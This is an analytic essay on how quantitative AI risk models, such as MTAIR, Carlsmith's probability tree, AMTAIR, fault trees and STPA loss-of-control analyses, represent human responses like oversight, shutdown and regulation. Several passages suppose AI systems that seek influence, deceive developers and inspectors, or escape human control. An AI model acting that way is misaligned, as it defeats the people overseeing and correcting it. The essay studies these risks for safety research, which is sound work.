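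In the model, a project gains a decisive advantage only if it is able to and also pursues it. It may pursue the advantage because the AI seeks influence or because the project's members direct an obedient AI to seek it. If the members' aims are bad enough, catastrophe can follow even though the AI does exactly what they ask. The model therefore includes a harmful choice by people, but represents it as an uncertain fact about who those people turn out to be.

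For gradual loss of control, the most important human variable is society's dependence on AI. If people don't depend on AI systems, they may still be able to "pull the plug" or recover after a collapse. Dependence is more likely if there is a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop and AI speeds up economic growth. It is the model's clearest case of a human response with an economic input. But the dependence node concerns whether people could switch the systems off, and the model has no separate step for whether they would choose to.

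One version of loss of control doesn't involve misaligned AI. In "Extreme Moloch", a name from a well-known essay about destructive competition, AI gives individuals and groups more of what they want, and competition between them destroys most of what they value. The model represents the many human choices behind this outcome as a single condition, that extreme competition would have this effect.

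| Where people act | What they do | Encoding | Inputs the team describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Fund safety research | A choice for the model's user | None |
| Extra time | Recognise an alarm and speed up research | Chance node | Whether people recognise a "fire alarm" |
| Correct course as we go | Notice and fix misbehaviour | Conditional response node | Corrigibility, deception, influence-seeking, speed of progress (all technical) |
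| Governing systems | Stop a project gaining decisive advantage | Chance node | None |
| Pursuit of advantage | Direct an obedient AI to seek power | Chance node | Whether the AI is aligned with the project's members |
| Dependence on AI | Hand over work and control | Conditional response node | Incentive to remove humans, economic growth |

### What the team left out

People could also avoid misaligned HLMI by agreeing never to build it. The team notes that the model does not capture this possibility, so a user studying a permanent ban would have to override the model's estimate of when HLMI arrives.

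The team also acknowledges that its model simplifies loss of control in several ways. The team considers the logic too binary, since an outcome either happens or doesn't and causes lead to effects too rigidly. The model also omits cases in which humanity loses control temporarily and then recovers, and worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not.

All three simplifications affect the human response. Regulation usually succeeds only in part, for example by delaying a dangerous system or limiting where companies can use it, and binary logic cannot represent partial success. Without recovery, a response that comes late but eventually works counts as a failure. In a mixed world, people might use aligned systems to defend themselves against misaligned ones, or a careless developer might undo the work of a careful one.

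### Arrows that show inference

An arrow in the MTAIR model means that information about one node should change the estimate for another. The team states explicitly that the first node does not have to cause the second. This was a sensible choice for mapping a debate, because many arguments about AI rely on analogies. For example, the history of companies and states can inform an estimate of whether AI systems will seek influence, even if that history has no effect on the systems.

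The drawback appears when someone uses the model to evaluate a policy. Changing a node by hand is an intervention, and the model gets its effects right only if the arrows represent causation. In an invented example, half of all possible worlds are cautious about AI and half are reckless. Cautious worlds have strict government oversight 80% of the time and a 5% risk of catastrophe. Reckless worlds have strict oversight 20% of the time and a 15% risk. The oversight itself has no effect on the risk.

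The overall risk is 10%. In worlds with strict oversight it is 7%, because those worlds are more likely to be cautious ones. A modeller could properly draw an arrow from oversight to catastrophe to show this correlation. But a user who set oversight to "strict" to test a new law would see the risk fall from 10% to 7%, even though the example is constructed so that the law would leave it at 10%.

The team wanted the model to help with decisions, such as which safety strategy to pursue. To use it this way, someone would have to check which arrows on each path from a policy to an outcome are causal.

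### How far the numbers got

Most of the published work is the qualitative map. The plan was to add probabilities from experts, let users replace them with their own, and calculate the outputs by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with values drawn at random from the stated distributions. According to Analytica, Englander worked in a second phase with Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion of Lumina, which makes the Analytica software, to quantify selected forecasts and the effects of interventions.

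The project's work on elicitation, the structured collection of probabilities from experts, stopped at an early stage. The team worried that experts would answer different questions without realising it. If two people mean different things by high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), averaging their forecasts of its arrival makes little sense. So the team began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. Participants sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their reasons, while an interviewer asks how they understand each term. When the team described the method, it had tried it internally but not with outside experts, and it hadn't settled how to summarise the results other than through long qualitative discussion.

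The team planned to allow for doubts about the whole exercise, which it called meta-uncertainties, such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts, possible errors in the model's structure, and factors nobody has thought of. It also discussed who should count as an expert, giving AI safety researchers, machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists and evolutionary biologists as examples. They could help with most of the technical modules, but none specialises in how governments or companies behave, which is the subject of the governing systems node.

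### Carlsmith's tree in Analytica

In 2023, members of the project published a smaller, quantitative model, an interactive version of Carlsmith's probability tree. Users set a probability for each of the six premises with a slider, or choose the estimates of one or more of the reviewers from the previous section. In this version, the fifth premise is explicitly about people: the human response to a catastrophe will not be enough to stop AI systems from taking over completely. The model still encodes that response as a fixed probability, which the user has to supply.

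The modellers say that one advantage of their approach is that it can help estimate the value of policies. As a precedent, they describe a model that helped to settle a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. It focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved eventually supported the same plan. The AI model has assumptions but no comparable list of options. Its inputs are the six premises, some general reasons for trusting or doubting the argument, and weights for combining them. As with the original tree, a user who wants to evaluate a policy has to guess how it would affect each premise.

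Much of the new work concerns disagreement between experts. The reviewers' estimates differ so widely that the modellers replaced each probability with a distribution fitted to the spread of answers. Starting from Carlsmith's numbers, the median risk estimate falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the spread increases.

The modellers explain that uncertainty about the premises only appears to make the world safer. If two independent premises are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, their product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is only 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. Someone deciding what to do about the risk should use the mean, which hardly changes with more uncertainty of this kind. If the modellers had instead multiplied the probabilities of the conditions for survival, the same uncertainty would have appeared to make the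 world more dangerous.

The mean stays the same only if the premises are independent. In general, for two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together. The modellers treat the covariance as zero, although they doubt that it really is. A shared institutional cause would appear in this term. In the previous section's example of good and bad institutions, the covariance between premises 4 and 5 is 0.075. It raises the chance that both are true from 26% to 33.5%.

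The human response also enters the model through one of the "outside views" that users can combine with Carlsmith's argument. Outside views judge a forecast by how similar forecasts have done in the past, and this one concerns predictions of existential catastrophe. The modellers suggest that such predictions may suffer from "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster they can see coming. A warning often describes what will happen if nobody acts, and listeners may mistake it for a forecast. The modellers point out that even the Cold War rivals avoided nuclear war.

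This concern is reasonable, but correcting for it in the final estimate may count the response twice, because premises 4 and 5 already allow for a response. Correcting those premises directly would be safer.

Participants in a later workshop on the model found other gaps. They wanted to split the third premise to separate the difficulty of building aligned systems from the likelihood that developers build misaligned ones. They also pointed out that the model didn't make clear that detecting misalignment would affect the decision to deploy. The fourth premise was hard to estimate because participants had to average over worlds where aligned AI was already helping with defence, worlds where earlier warnings had led to a strong response, and worlds where a dangerous system appeared without warning.

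The modellers considered two other structures. One would merge the last three premises into a single probability that misaligned AI takes over, which would make the model shorter but hide the human response completely. The other would start from what survival requires, namely technical alignment, good deployment decisions and coordination. The last two are human choices. How prominent the human response is therefore depends heavily on how the modeller divides up the problem.

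### Extracting networks automatically

Building a model like MTAIR by hand takes a lot of expert time. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, proposes using language models for most of this work. The system, AMTAIR, converts a prose argument into a Bayesian network in two stages. First, a language model lists the variables and which ones influence which others, and people can check this structure before any probabilities are added. Then the software generates a question for each probability the network needs, and a language model answers it from the text, or infers a plausible value when the text gives none.

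Meyer's main test case is Carlsmith's report. The chapter *AMTAIR* describes the resulting network, which has 23 nodes, 29 arrows and more than a hundred probabilities to fill in. One node represents the decision whether to deploy a potentially misaligned system, and its value is either "deploy" or "withhold". The probabilities of these values depend on how strong the incentives to build such systems are and whether the AI deceives people.

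| Incentives | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

This is a conditional response node, and it includes a link that Carlsmith discusses in prose but leaves out of his tree. Unlike the "Correct course as we go" module, it has an economic input as well as a technical one. In the table, weaker incentives lower the chance of deployment by 45 percentage points if the AI is not deceptive, but by only 30 if it is. This may be because a developer has less reason to hold back a system that appears safe.

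The table still lists probabilities, and the node has no payoffs, so a new liability law would change the developer's behaviour in the model only if someone rewrote the table or changed the incentives node. The source of the numbers is also unclear. The network lists an overall deployment probability of 70%, and Meyer attributes a 70% chance of deploying a misaligned system to Carlsmith's original model. But none of Carlsmith's six premises has that probability, and none is about the deployment decision alone.

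Meyer represents a policy as a change to the network, such as a different probability or a new node for a review board. In the worked example, mandatory safety certification lowers the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. The arithmetic is plausible, since a risk proportional to deployment would fall to between 0.7% and 1.4%. But the example is only an illustration. Its result depends almost entirely on the assumed effectiveness of certification, which is based loosely on regulation in other fields.

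The example also treats certification as equally effective whether or not the AI is deceptive. An AI that can deceive a developer can probably deceive an inspector too, so certification would work worst on the systems that are most important to catch. A small change to the network, making certification's effectiveness depend on the deception node, could greatly change the result.

Part of the published network implies a catastrophe risk of about 20% but lists the risk as 5%. The higher figure comes from a 20.8% probability of human disempowerment and a 95% probability that catastrophe follows. The 20.8% is exactly the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, so the extraction seems to have left out premises 4 and 5, which contain most of the human response. A user who tested a policy on this part of the network would start from a risk about four times too high.

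In *AMTAIR*, Meyer does not report a measured accuracy for the system. The chapter describes comprehensive benchmarking as future work and presents 70–80% structural accuracy as a level at which the system could be useful. Meyer reports, without giving figures, that the probabilities AMTAIR took from Carlsmith's text fell within the range of human interpretations. An appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, notes that accuracy is hard to define because experts can reasonably disagree about an argument's structure.

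The strongest evidence comes from two readers with experience in formal logic. They independently converted a different paper, on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk, into a network. The appendix *Bucknall Case Study* reports that they identified the same main causal pathways, but their probabilities differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. The paper gave few numbers, so the readers had to interpret phrases such as "may intensify".

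Differences of that size matter for the deployment node. If a second reader of Carlsmith put the chance of deployment at 40% instead of 70%, and the risk fell in proportion, the risk would drop from 5% to about 2.9% without any change in policy. That drop is more than half the effect of certification in Meyer's example.

The readers' network shows a shared cause that is easy to miss in a tree. One node is compromised political decision-making, which AI can bring about through social media and recommendation systems. Arrows run from this node to nuclear conflict, pandemics and climate catastrophe. In this network, AI can damage the institutions that would have to respond to several dangers, so the responses could all fail together.

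But the influence can run only one way, because a Bayesian network cannot contain loops. In reality, an accident may lead to a new law, which may change what companies deploy and so affect the chance of another accident. Meyer acknowledges in the chapter *Discussion* the objection that these networks can leave out feedback loops and institutional responses. One suggested remedy is to use them alongside agent-based models, which simulate many actors responding to one another over time.

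## Which other AI risk models give human choices a node of their own?

Several other AI risk models represent people more explicitly than the MTAIR model does. We can compare them by asking who makes each human choice, what they know at the time, what they want, and what the choice changes. A complete decision node specifies all four, but most published AI risk models specify only some.

### Review boards in a fault tree

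Barrett and Baum's fault tree for AI catastrophe, ASI-PATH, includes five decision nodes for things people could do to lower the risk. Review boards could assess AI research projects and block or defund the dangerous ones. People could also encourage safety research, enhance human abilities to keep up with AI, confine AI systems to limit their effect on the outside world, or use some AI systems to restrain others. Barrett and Baum focus mostly on the effects of such choices.

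Arrows run from each decision to the events it could influence. The review boards node has a separate arrow to each route by which someone might build a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The model uses these instead of a simpler single arrow to "seed AI is created" because a board might be better at blocking some routes than others. Barrett and Baum suggest that a board could be fairly effective against an AI modelled partly on the human brain, because building one might require a large dedicated project. It could be less effective against an AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet.

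In an invented example, there is an 8% chance that a brain-like project produces a dangerous seed AI and a 2% chance that one emerges from networks instead. A board would prevent 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, cutting the total risk from 10% to 3.4%, or by about two-thirds. If the 8% and 2% were swapped, the same board would cut the total only to 7.6%, or by about a quarter. A modeller who drew one arrow from the board to the total risk, and assumed it always meant a two-thirds cut, would overestimate the board's effect in the second case.

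The decision to encourage safety research has 30 arrows because the tree distinguishes three approaches to giving an AI safe goals, five ways each could fail (for example, nobody tries it or an adversary interferes), and whether the failure happens before or during the AI's self-improvement.

Barrett and Baum label some gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know whether one good safety measure would be enough or whether several are necessary. The answer could matter more than any of the decisions. With four measures that each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall failure rate would be 6% if one working measure were enough and 94% if all four had to work.

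The model includes much less about how people would make these choices. Barrett and Baum describe no utility nodes and no arrows into the decision nodes. As with the Investment node in MTAIR, the options are those open to the model's users, who could be governments, companies, funders or individual researchers. Barrett and Baum do discuss how a board might fail by misjudging a project, lacking authority in another country or never hearing about a secret project. A fuller model could represent the board's imperfect assessment as a chance node with an arrow into its decision node.

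One important choice by developers, whether to create a superintelligence without any containment, appears as a chance node instead. Developers may do this because they cannot contain the system, think containment would not work, or want the system to gain power. The node has an arrow from the review boards node, so it has the form of a conditional response node, but it has no probabilities. ASI-PATH uses only true and false values because Barrett and Baum thought rigorous estimates would take much more research.

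### Incentives in Pilditch's network

Toby Pilditch, an expert in modelling complex inference problems and not in AI, built a smaller network with a full set of numbers. The essay *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* estimates the risk that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. Pilditch's network has 11 true-or-false variables. Five have no parents, and Pilditch gives each a central probability for 2070:

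- AGI is feasible and affordable (65%).
- A viable design exists (65%).
- The people deploying the AGI cannot tell how dangerous it is (50%).
- They do not understand the wider system in which they are deploying it (40%).
- That wider system gives an AGI the means to cause a catastrophe (20%).

The other six variables depend on these. Three are whether the AGI's goals are misaligned, whether it can escape human control, and whether it has enough power to cause a catastrophe. Pilditch compares these three to motive, opportunity and means in a murder case. The remaining three are whether people have an incentive to build and deploy the AGI, whether someone builds it, and whether a catastrophe follows.

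The model represents the human response mainly in the incentive node. The probability of an incentive is 80% whatever the AGI is like if the deployers can't see the danger, but depends on what they see if they can.

| What the deployers can see | AGI has the power to cause catastrophe | AGI lacks that power |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and uncontrollable | 1% | 1% |
| Misaligned but controllable | 60% | 70% |
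| Aligned but uncontrollable | 30% | 70% |
| Aligned and controllable | 70% | 80% |

The incentive node is a conditional response node that comes close to a policy. It gives a response to everything the deployers might observe, and its percentages are broadly what you would expect from someone who wants a useful AGI and fears a disaster. But Pilditch entered the percentages directly instead of deriving them from payoffs, and calls them speculative. The deployment node in AMTAIR isn't based on payoffs either.

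The incentive affects two later events. If AGI is feasible and a design exists, the probability that someone builds it is 95% with an incentive and 50% without one. The 50% is a compromise between the view that competition and curiosity make AGI inevitable and the view that projects stall without investment. Once someone has built an AGI that meets all the other conditions for catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 95% with an incentive and 10% without one. Pilditch gives the 10% a range of 0% to 40%, to allow for anything from severe crackdowns to inevitable deployment. The allowance for crackdowns is the closest the network comes to including a regulator.

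For each year, Pilditch ran the network 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from distributions around the central values. The average risk of catastrophe was 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. If someone has built AGI by those dates, the figures are 5.3% and 11.2%.

To check how much the human response matters, we can multiply out the central values for 2070, which gives a risk of 1.6%. The risk would be 2.9% if the deployers could never see the danger and 0.2% if they always could. That drop of more than nine-tenths depends on Pilditch's assumption that people who see a misaligned, uncontrollable AGI almost never want it. Soares, who expects governments and companies to waste their warnings, would probably reject that assumption. If the table's 1% for this assumption were 40%, the risk with full visibility would be 1.6%.

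The order of events is also a problem. In the model, people's incentive to build an AGI depends on the dangers they see in it, so they have to learn about the system before it exists. Separate nodes for building and deployment would let a developer build a system, test it and then hold it back. Pilditch also calculates each year separately, so an accident in 2050 can't make people more careful in 2051. Warning shots help justify several inputs, but the model never includes them as events people could respond to. Pilditch suggests a dynamic Bayesian network, which links one period to the next, as a possible improvement.

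### Attackers, defenders and regulators in misuse models

Models of AI misuse have to include people, because someone has to decide to launch an attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The modellers choose a set of scenarios, break each one into measurable factors, and estimate the risk when attackers have little or no help from AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, usually benchmark scores, and ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise. Finally, they combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. For cyberattacks, the calculation is roughly

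expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, including ransomware against smaller companies and attacks on infrastructure. In seven of the nine, the best AI systems at the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks used. All four factors contributed to the increase. The modellers present these results as tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

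In these models, an attacker's decision to attack is counted in the number of attackers, and a defender's precautions are included in the probability that an attack fails. Experts can allow for motives when they estimate the number of attackers, for example by expecting better AI to tempt less skilled criminals. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, even though easier attacks should attract more people. If a new defence halves the success rate, the model halves the damage, but the damage would fall by two-thirds if the defence also led a third of the attackers to give up.

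Attackers can also respond by changing their methods. The SaferAI method includes a "CHOICE" gate for cases where an attacker must commit to one route, such as smuggling data out through a hidden network channel or paying an insider to carry it out on a USB stick. Suppose 70% of attackers use the network, where they succeed 60% of the time, and 30% use an insider, where they succeed 50% of the time. The overall success rate is 57%. Defenders then reduce success over the network to 10%. If the same share of attackers keeps using each route, the overall rate falls to 22%. If the attackers notice and all switch to insiders, it falls only to 50%. In a model, attackers would make this switch if their choice of route were a decision node instead of a set of fixed shares.

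Murray and colleagues generally avoid steps whose outcome would change the path of an attack. This keeps the calculation manageable and makes each step easier for experts to estimate. But it also makes the models poorly suited to attackers who adapt.

AI developers don't make choices in the cyber models either. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because they have bypassed its safeguards or modified a model with downloadable weights. A company's decision to withhold a model therefore can't change the estimate unless the user changes this assumption.

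Regulators are also outside the calculation. SaferAI expects regulators and companies to compare the estimated damage with a limit on acceptable risk and then decide which safeguards they need. Leaving regulators out makes sense because a regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know the risk if it does nothing. The estimate is therefore closer to a baseline than to a forecast.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also leave decisions about how to respond to risk outside their Bayesian network. They reviewed AI companies' safety frameworks and found that most thresholds were yes-or-no tests of capability, often with vague terms such as "meaningful" or "significant". They propose breaking each threshold into variables, such as the quality of malicious code an AI can write, and combining them in a network that analysts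 update with test results and data on real attacks. If the estimated risk became intolerable, developers and oversight bodies could halt development, restrict deployment or invest more in safeguards.

A threshold of this kind is in effect a policy, but the proposed network has no node for the decision. It therefore can't represent a company that crosses the threshold and releases its model anyway, or one that moves the threshold. Companies do revise their thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, an early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later removed this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

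They also criticise frameworks that compare each new model with existing AI rather than with a world without AI. If a company's rule allowed each release to carry up to 10% more risk than the last, ten releases could multiply the risk by 2.6 without breaking the rule.

### Organisations as controllers

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe decision-making inside an AI company in far more detail in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents from AI developers to study a generic company that uses an AI coding agent on its own software. One of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if no single part breaks.

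In STPA, a controller is any person, team or machine that acts on something else and receives feedback from it. Its "process model" is what it believes about the thing it controls, and its "control algorithm" is how it decides what to do. These are close to an agent's information and policy in an influence diagram, except that a process model can be wrong or out of date and a control algorithm need not be optimal.

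The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which in this case has three controllers: a safety oversight team, the software engineers and the AI agent. Next, they consider how each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. For example, the oversight team might shut down a running copy of the agent only after the agent has produced something harmful.

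The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. With the help of a language model, Carlucci and colleagues produced about 250 of these loss scenarios. The scenarios were too specific to be useful, so a second copy of the language model grouped them into about 30 general types (the published list has 35). The researchers treat the list as a set of candidates, since the language model may have missed some scenarios or favoured others. Many of the types describe late or mistaken decisions:

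- The oversight team recognises the danger, but the company's approval process takes too long.
- A warning sits in a queue or gets lost among routine alerts.
- A manager knows the safe action but would pay a personal or organisational price for taking it.
- Each team assumes that another team is dealing with the problem.
- After many harmless alarms, staff stop responding to real ones.
- After a serious incident, staff overreact and shut down a system that is working normally. Their colleagues may then be less willing to follow the next shutdown order.

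A fixed probability that "people fail to stop the system" would combine all of these, although they need different remedies. Faster approval, for example, does not reassure a manager who expects to be punished for a shutdown.

The study also shows it can be hard to tell who makes a decision. Using a related method, Carlucci and colleagues looked for the person or team responsible for each safety measure in companies' published frameworks and in current law. They found no named owner for four responsibilities, including the power to pause or restrict a model after losing confidence in it. They did find an executive who could allow temporary internal deployment before a full audit. A company may have assigned the four responsibilities privately, but an outside modeller adding a decision node for "pause the model" would not know whose information and goals to put in it.

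A third method covers how safeguards can weaken when everyone is doing their job normally. The same company policies guide the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring team. Under pressure to work faster, a company may grant more exceptions, remove alerts that rarely find anything and leave its review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can weaken several safeguards at once.

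Carlucci and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities and do not rank the scenarios. They argue that a ranking would need data companies have not published, such as how often incidents happen and how many alerts reviewers can handle. Readers therefore cannot use the study to estimate the total risk or tell which remedy would reduce it most.

The loss scenarios identify delays in monitoring and approval, but deciding which to fix first requires probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that harmful code takes between 0 and 120 minutes to spread beyond recall, with every time equally likely. Monitoring takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm and approval for a shutdown takes another 60, so the company stops the code in time in 25% of cases. Halving the monitoring delay would raise this to 37.5%, while halving the approval delay would raise it to 50%.

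The two groups disagree about whether such numbers are possible for loss of control. Murray and colleagues believe their method should extend to it, though they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Carlucci and colleagues argue that it would fail at every stage, because there is no established way to break loss of control into steps, no such catastrophe has ever happened, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are immature. Their objection is strongest for the probability of the catastrophe itself, but a company could already measure some of the human parts, such as how long it takes to approve a shutdown.

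The table compares the five models.

| Model | Who chooses | What they know | What they want | What the choice changes | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | The model's users | Not specified | Lower risk, but no utility node | Many events in the fault tree | No |
| Pilditch | People building and deploying AGI | Its dangers, if visible | Implied by the incentive table | Whether someone builds AGI and whether it causes catastrophe | Yes |
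| Murray and colleagues | Attackers | Not specified | Left to experts' judgement | Number and success of attacks | Yes |
| Jackson and colleagues | Developers and oversight bodies, outside the network | The network's risk estimate | Stay within the threshold | Development, deployment and safeguards | Yes, for the risk only |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Engineers, safety staff and the AI agent | Feedback that may be late or wrong | Described in some scenarios | Code, permissions and shutdowns | No |

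### A planner who chooses for everyone

None of these models has an agent with a utility function, so they can't be used to work out the best choice. Some economists work it out with a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for all of humanity. *The A.I. Dilemma* by Charles Jones, a well-known example, weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction.

In a simple model of this kind, the planner decides how many years to run advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. When the planner switches the AI off, the risk ends and consumption stays where it is. The planner chooses the number of years, T, that maximises

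e^(−0.01T) × u(e^(0.1T))

where the first term is the chance that humanity survives and u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, which starts at 1.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a 10% rise in consumption is worth more than a 1% risk of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose this ratio starts at six. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters relatively more.

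With the same technology, the total risk of extinction depends on how the planner values consumption. If u(c) = 6 + ln(c), the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows to about 55 times its original level, and the total risk is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with u(c) = 7 − 1/c, the planner stops after four and a half years, and the total risk is 4.4%.

The planner's decision also changes with the level of danger, whereas a fixed probability would not. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would stop using the AI when a year of life was worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times as much, so the planner would never switch the AI on, and the overall risk of extinction would fall from 33% to zero.

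This is the extreme case of a decision node, with one agent who has clear goals, complete control and perfect knowledge of the risk. Real decisions about AI involve many companies and governments, which may act too late, respond mainly to one another, or misjudge the danger. If the planner with the first utility function believed the annual risk was 1% when it was 2%, it would still plan to run the AI for 40 years, and the chance of extinction would be 55%.

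## When is an institution's choice a decision, and when is it an event?

Nobody who uses an AI risk model has a social planner's control over the outcome. A funder can pay for safety research but can't stop a laboratory from releasing a model. A laboratory can hold back its own model but not a rival's. A modeller therefore has to know who will use the answer before drawing "release the model" as a decision node.

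### Whose decision it is

Solving a decision node gives the action with the highest expected utility. This result is advice for an agent who can take that action, but anyone else needs to know what the agent will actually do, which may be quite different. In a model built to advise one agent, that agent's choices are decision nodes and everybody else's choices are chance nodes. For example, the release of a new AI model is a choice for the laboratory but an uncertain event for a funder. The philosopher Isaac Levi notes in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that the same proposition can describe an act in one decision problem and a state of the world in another.

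What an agent can observe also depends on which agent is deciding. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which was a hidden variable for every astronomer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A laboratory's internal test result may likewise be visible to the laboratory but hidden from the funder. Friedl and colleagues also point out that diagrams of an AI system usually treat only the system as an agent and leave its developers implicit, although the developers make decisions with limited information too.

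A formal model is wrong if it assigns the decisions of several parties to one imaginary agent. In the invented example, the developer's test flags 60% of misaligned AI models and 10% of safe ones. A funder is considering a grant for a better test, which would flag 90% of misaligned models and still only 10% of safe ones. The funder values releasing a model at 3% of what the world would lose in a catastrophe. It draws one decision node for its grant and another for the developer's release, adds a single utility node for its own values, and solves for both decisions.

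At a benefit-to-loss ratio of 0.03, the best policy is to withhold flagged models. In the funder's model, the risk is therefore 0.8% with the old test and 0.2% with the new one, so the grant appears to remove three-quarters of the risk. But if the developer's own ratio is 0.08, it releases everything with the old test. With the new test, 69% of flagged models are misaligned, so releasing one carries a 6.9% chance of catastrophe. That is below the developer's 8% threshold, so it still releases everything. The risk is 2% with either test, and the grant does not reduce it.

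The same mistake can make a useful policy look pointless. Suppose a regulator with the same values uses this model to evaluate an order to withhold flagged models. The order appears to have no benefit because the developer in the model already withholds them. The real developer doesn't, so the order would cut the risk from 2% to 0.8%. Analysts who model every institution as acting the way they would wish will overrate measures that depend on other people's cooperation and underrate those that make it unnecessary.

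Users of Barrett and Baum's fault tree could easily treat other people's choices as their own, because few users could make all five of its decisions. A company can confine its own system but can't give a review board legal authority over its competitors. In that company's model, whether the board gets this authority should be a chance node.

### Can an agent put a probability on its own choice?

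A laboratory could also make the opposite mistake and treat its own choice as an event. Suppose its managers are deciding whether to release a model, and their risk model gives a 30% chance that they will withhold it. It isn't obvious how they should use that number, and some philosophers think they shouldn't assign a probability to their own choice at all while they are making it.

The main defenders of this view are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing between options does not assign any of them a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that the agent does not assign them probabilities at all. The strong thesis applies only to the agent who is choosing, so onlookers can still forecast the choice.

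Spohn's simplest argument, from 1977, is that to choose well, you need to know how much you would like the results of each option, but not how likely you are to choose it. In the invented example, the expected utility of each of the developer's four policies was calculated from the test, the danger and the payoffs, without using the probability that the developer would adopt that policy.

Spohn also uses betting to argue that you have no probabilities for your own acts. If you think an event is 70% likely, you should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it happens. Whether you should take a bet depends only on the ratio of the price to the prize. Rabinowicz shows with an example why this fails for your own acts. Suppose you slightly prefer option B to option A, and would switch to A only for a gain of more than 4. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if you do A brings a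 gain of 5, so you take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio but brings a gain of only 2, so you turn it down. No single ratio describes your willingness to bet on A, so if probabilities are betting ratios, you have no probability for A.

Levi's argument also uses bets. Suppose a laboratory prefers withholding a model to releasing it, and someone offers it a bet that pays $1 if it withholds. The laboratory can take the bet and then withhold, so it should be willing to pay any price up to $1. If its probability of withholding equals the highest price it would pay, it must be certain that it will withhold. But Levi holds that an option you are certain you won't take is no longer open to you. The laboratory would then have only one option, leaving no bad options for the principles of rational choice to rule out.

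Rabinowicz replies that Levi has shown only that the laboratory would accept the bet together with withholding. It might still refuse the bet on its own if it had any doubt about what it would do next. He compares this to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes.

Both critics also deny that probabilities are always betting ratios, because offering a bet can change how likely the event is. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would probably lie awake if he stood to win a million dollars for it. He adds that an agent can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. For example, a release committee may be sure that it will follow its safety rule but not know what the rule requires until it reads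 the test results.

Hájek's positive case starts from the evidence you have about your own choice. You know how you and people like you have chosen before, and you may notice that you are leaning one way. If you are deciding between two job offers and one employer raises the salary by $10,000, it is natural to think you have become more likely to take that job, even though you are still deciding. He also thinks the strong thesis is especially implausible for groups, such as governments and companies. Part of its appeal is the feeling that we can't see ourselves as choosing and as predictable at the same moment, and a group has no such feelings.

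Some theories use the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, which Hájek describes, an agent repeatedly raises the probability of options that look better than its current state of indecision, until one option is almost certain. Rabinowicz suggests a more ordinary use, in which an agent avoids spending time on an unattractive option it is very unlikely to choose.

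Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of Spohn and Levi's view and argue that part of the dispute is about words. They compare a deliberating agent to an airport arrivals board that goes blank while it refreshes. The old arrival time may still be stored, but nobody should rely on it until the board has finished. The agent may also still have a record of its earlier forecast, and we can decide whether to call that record a probability.

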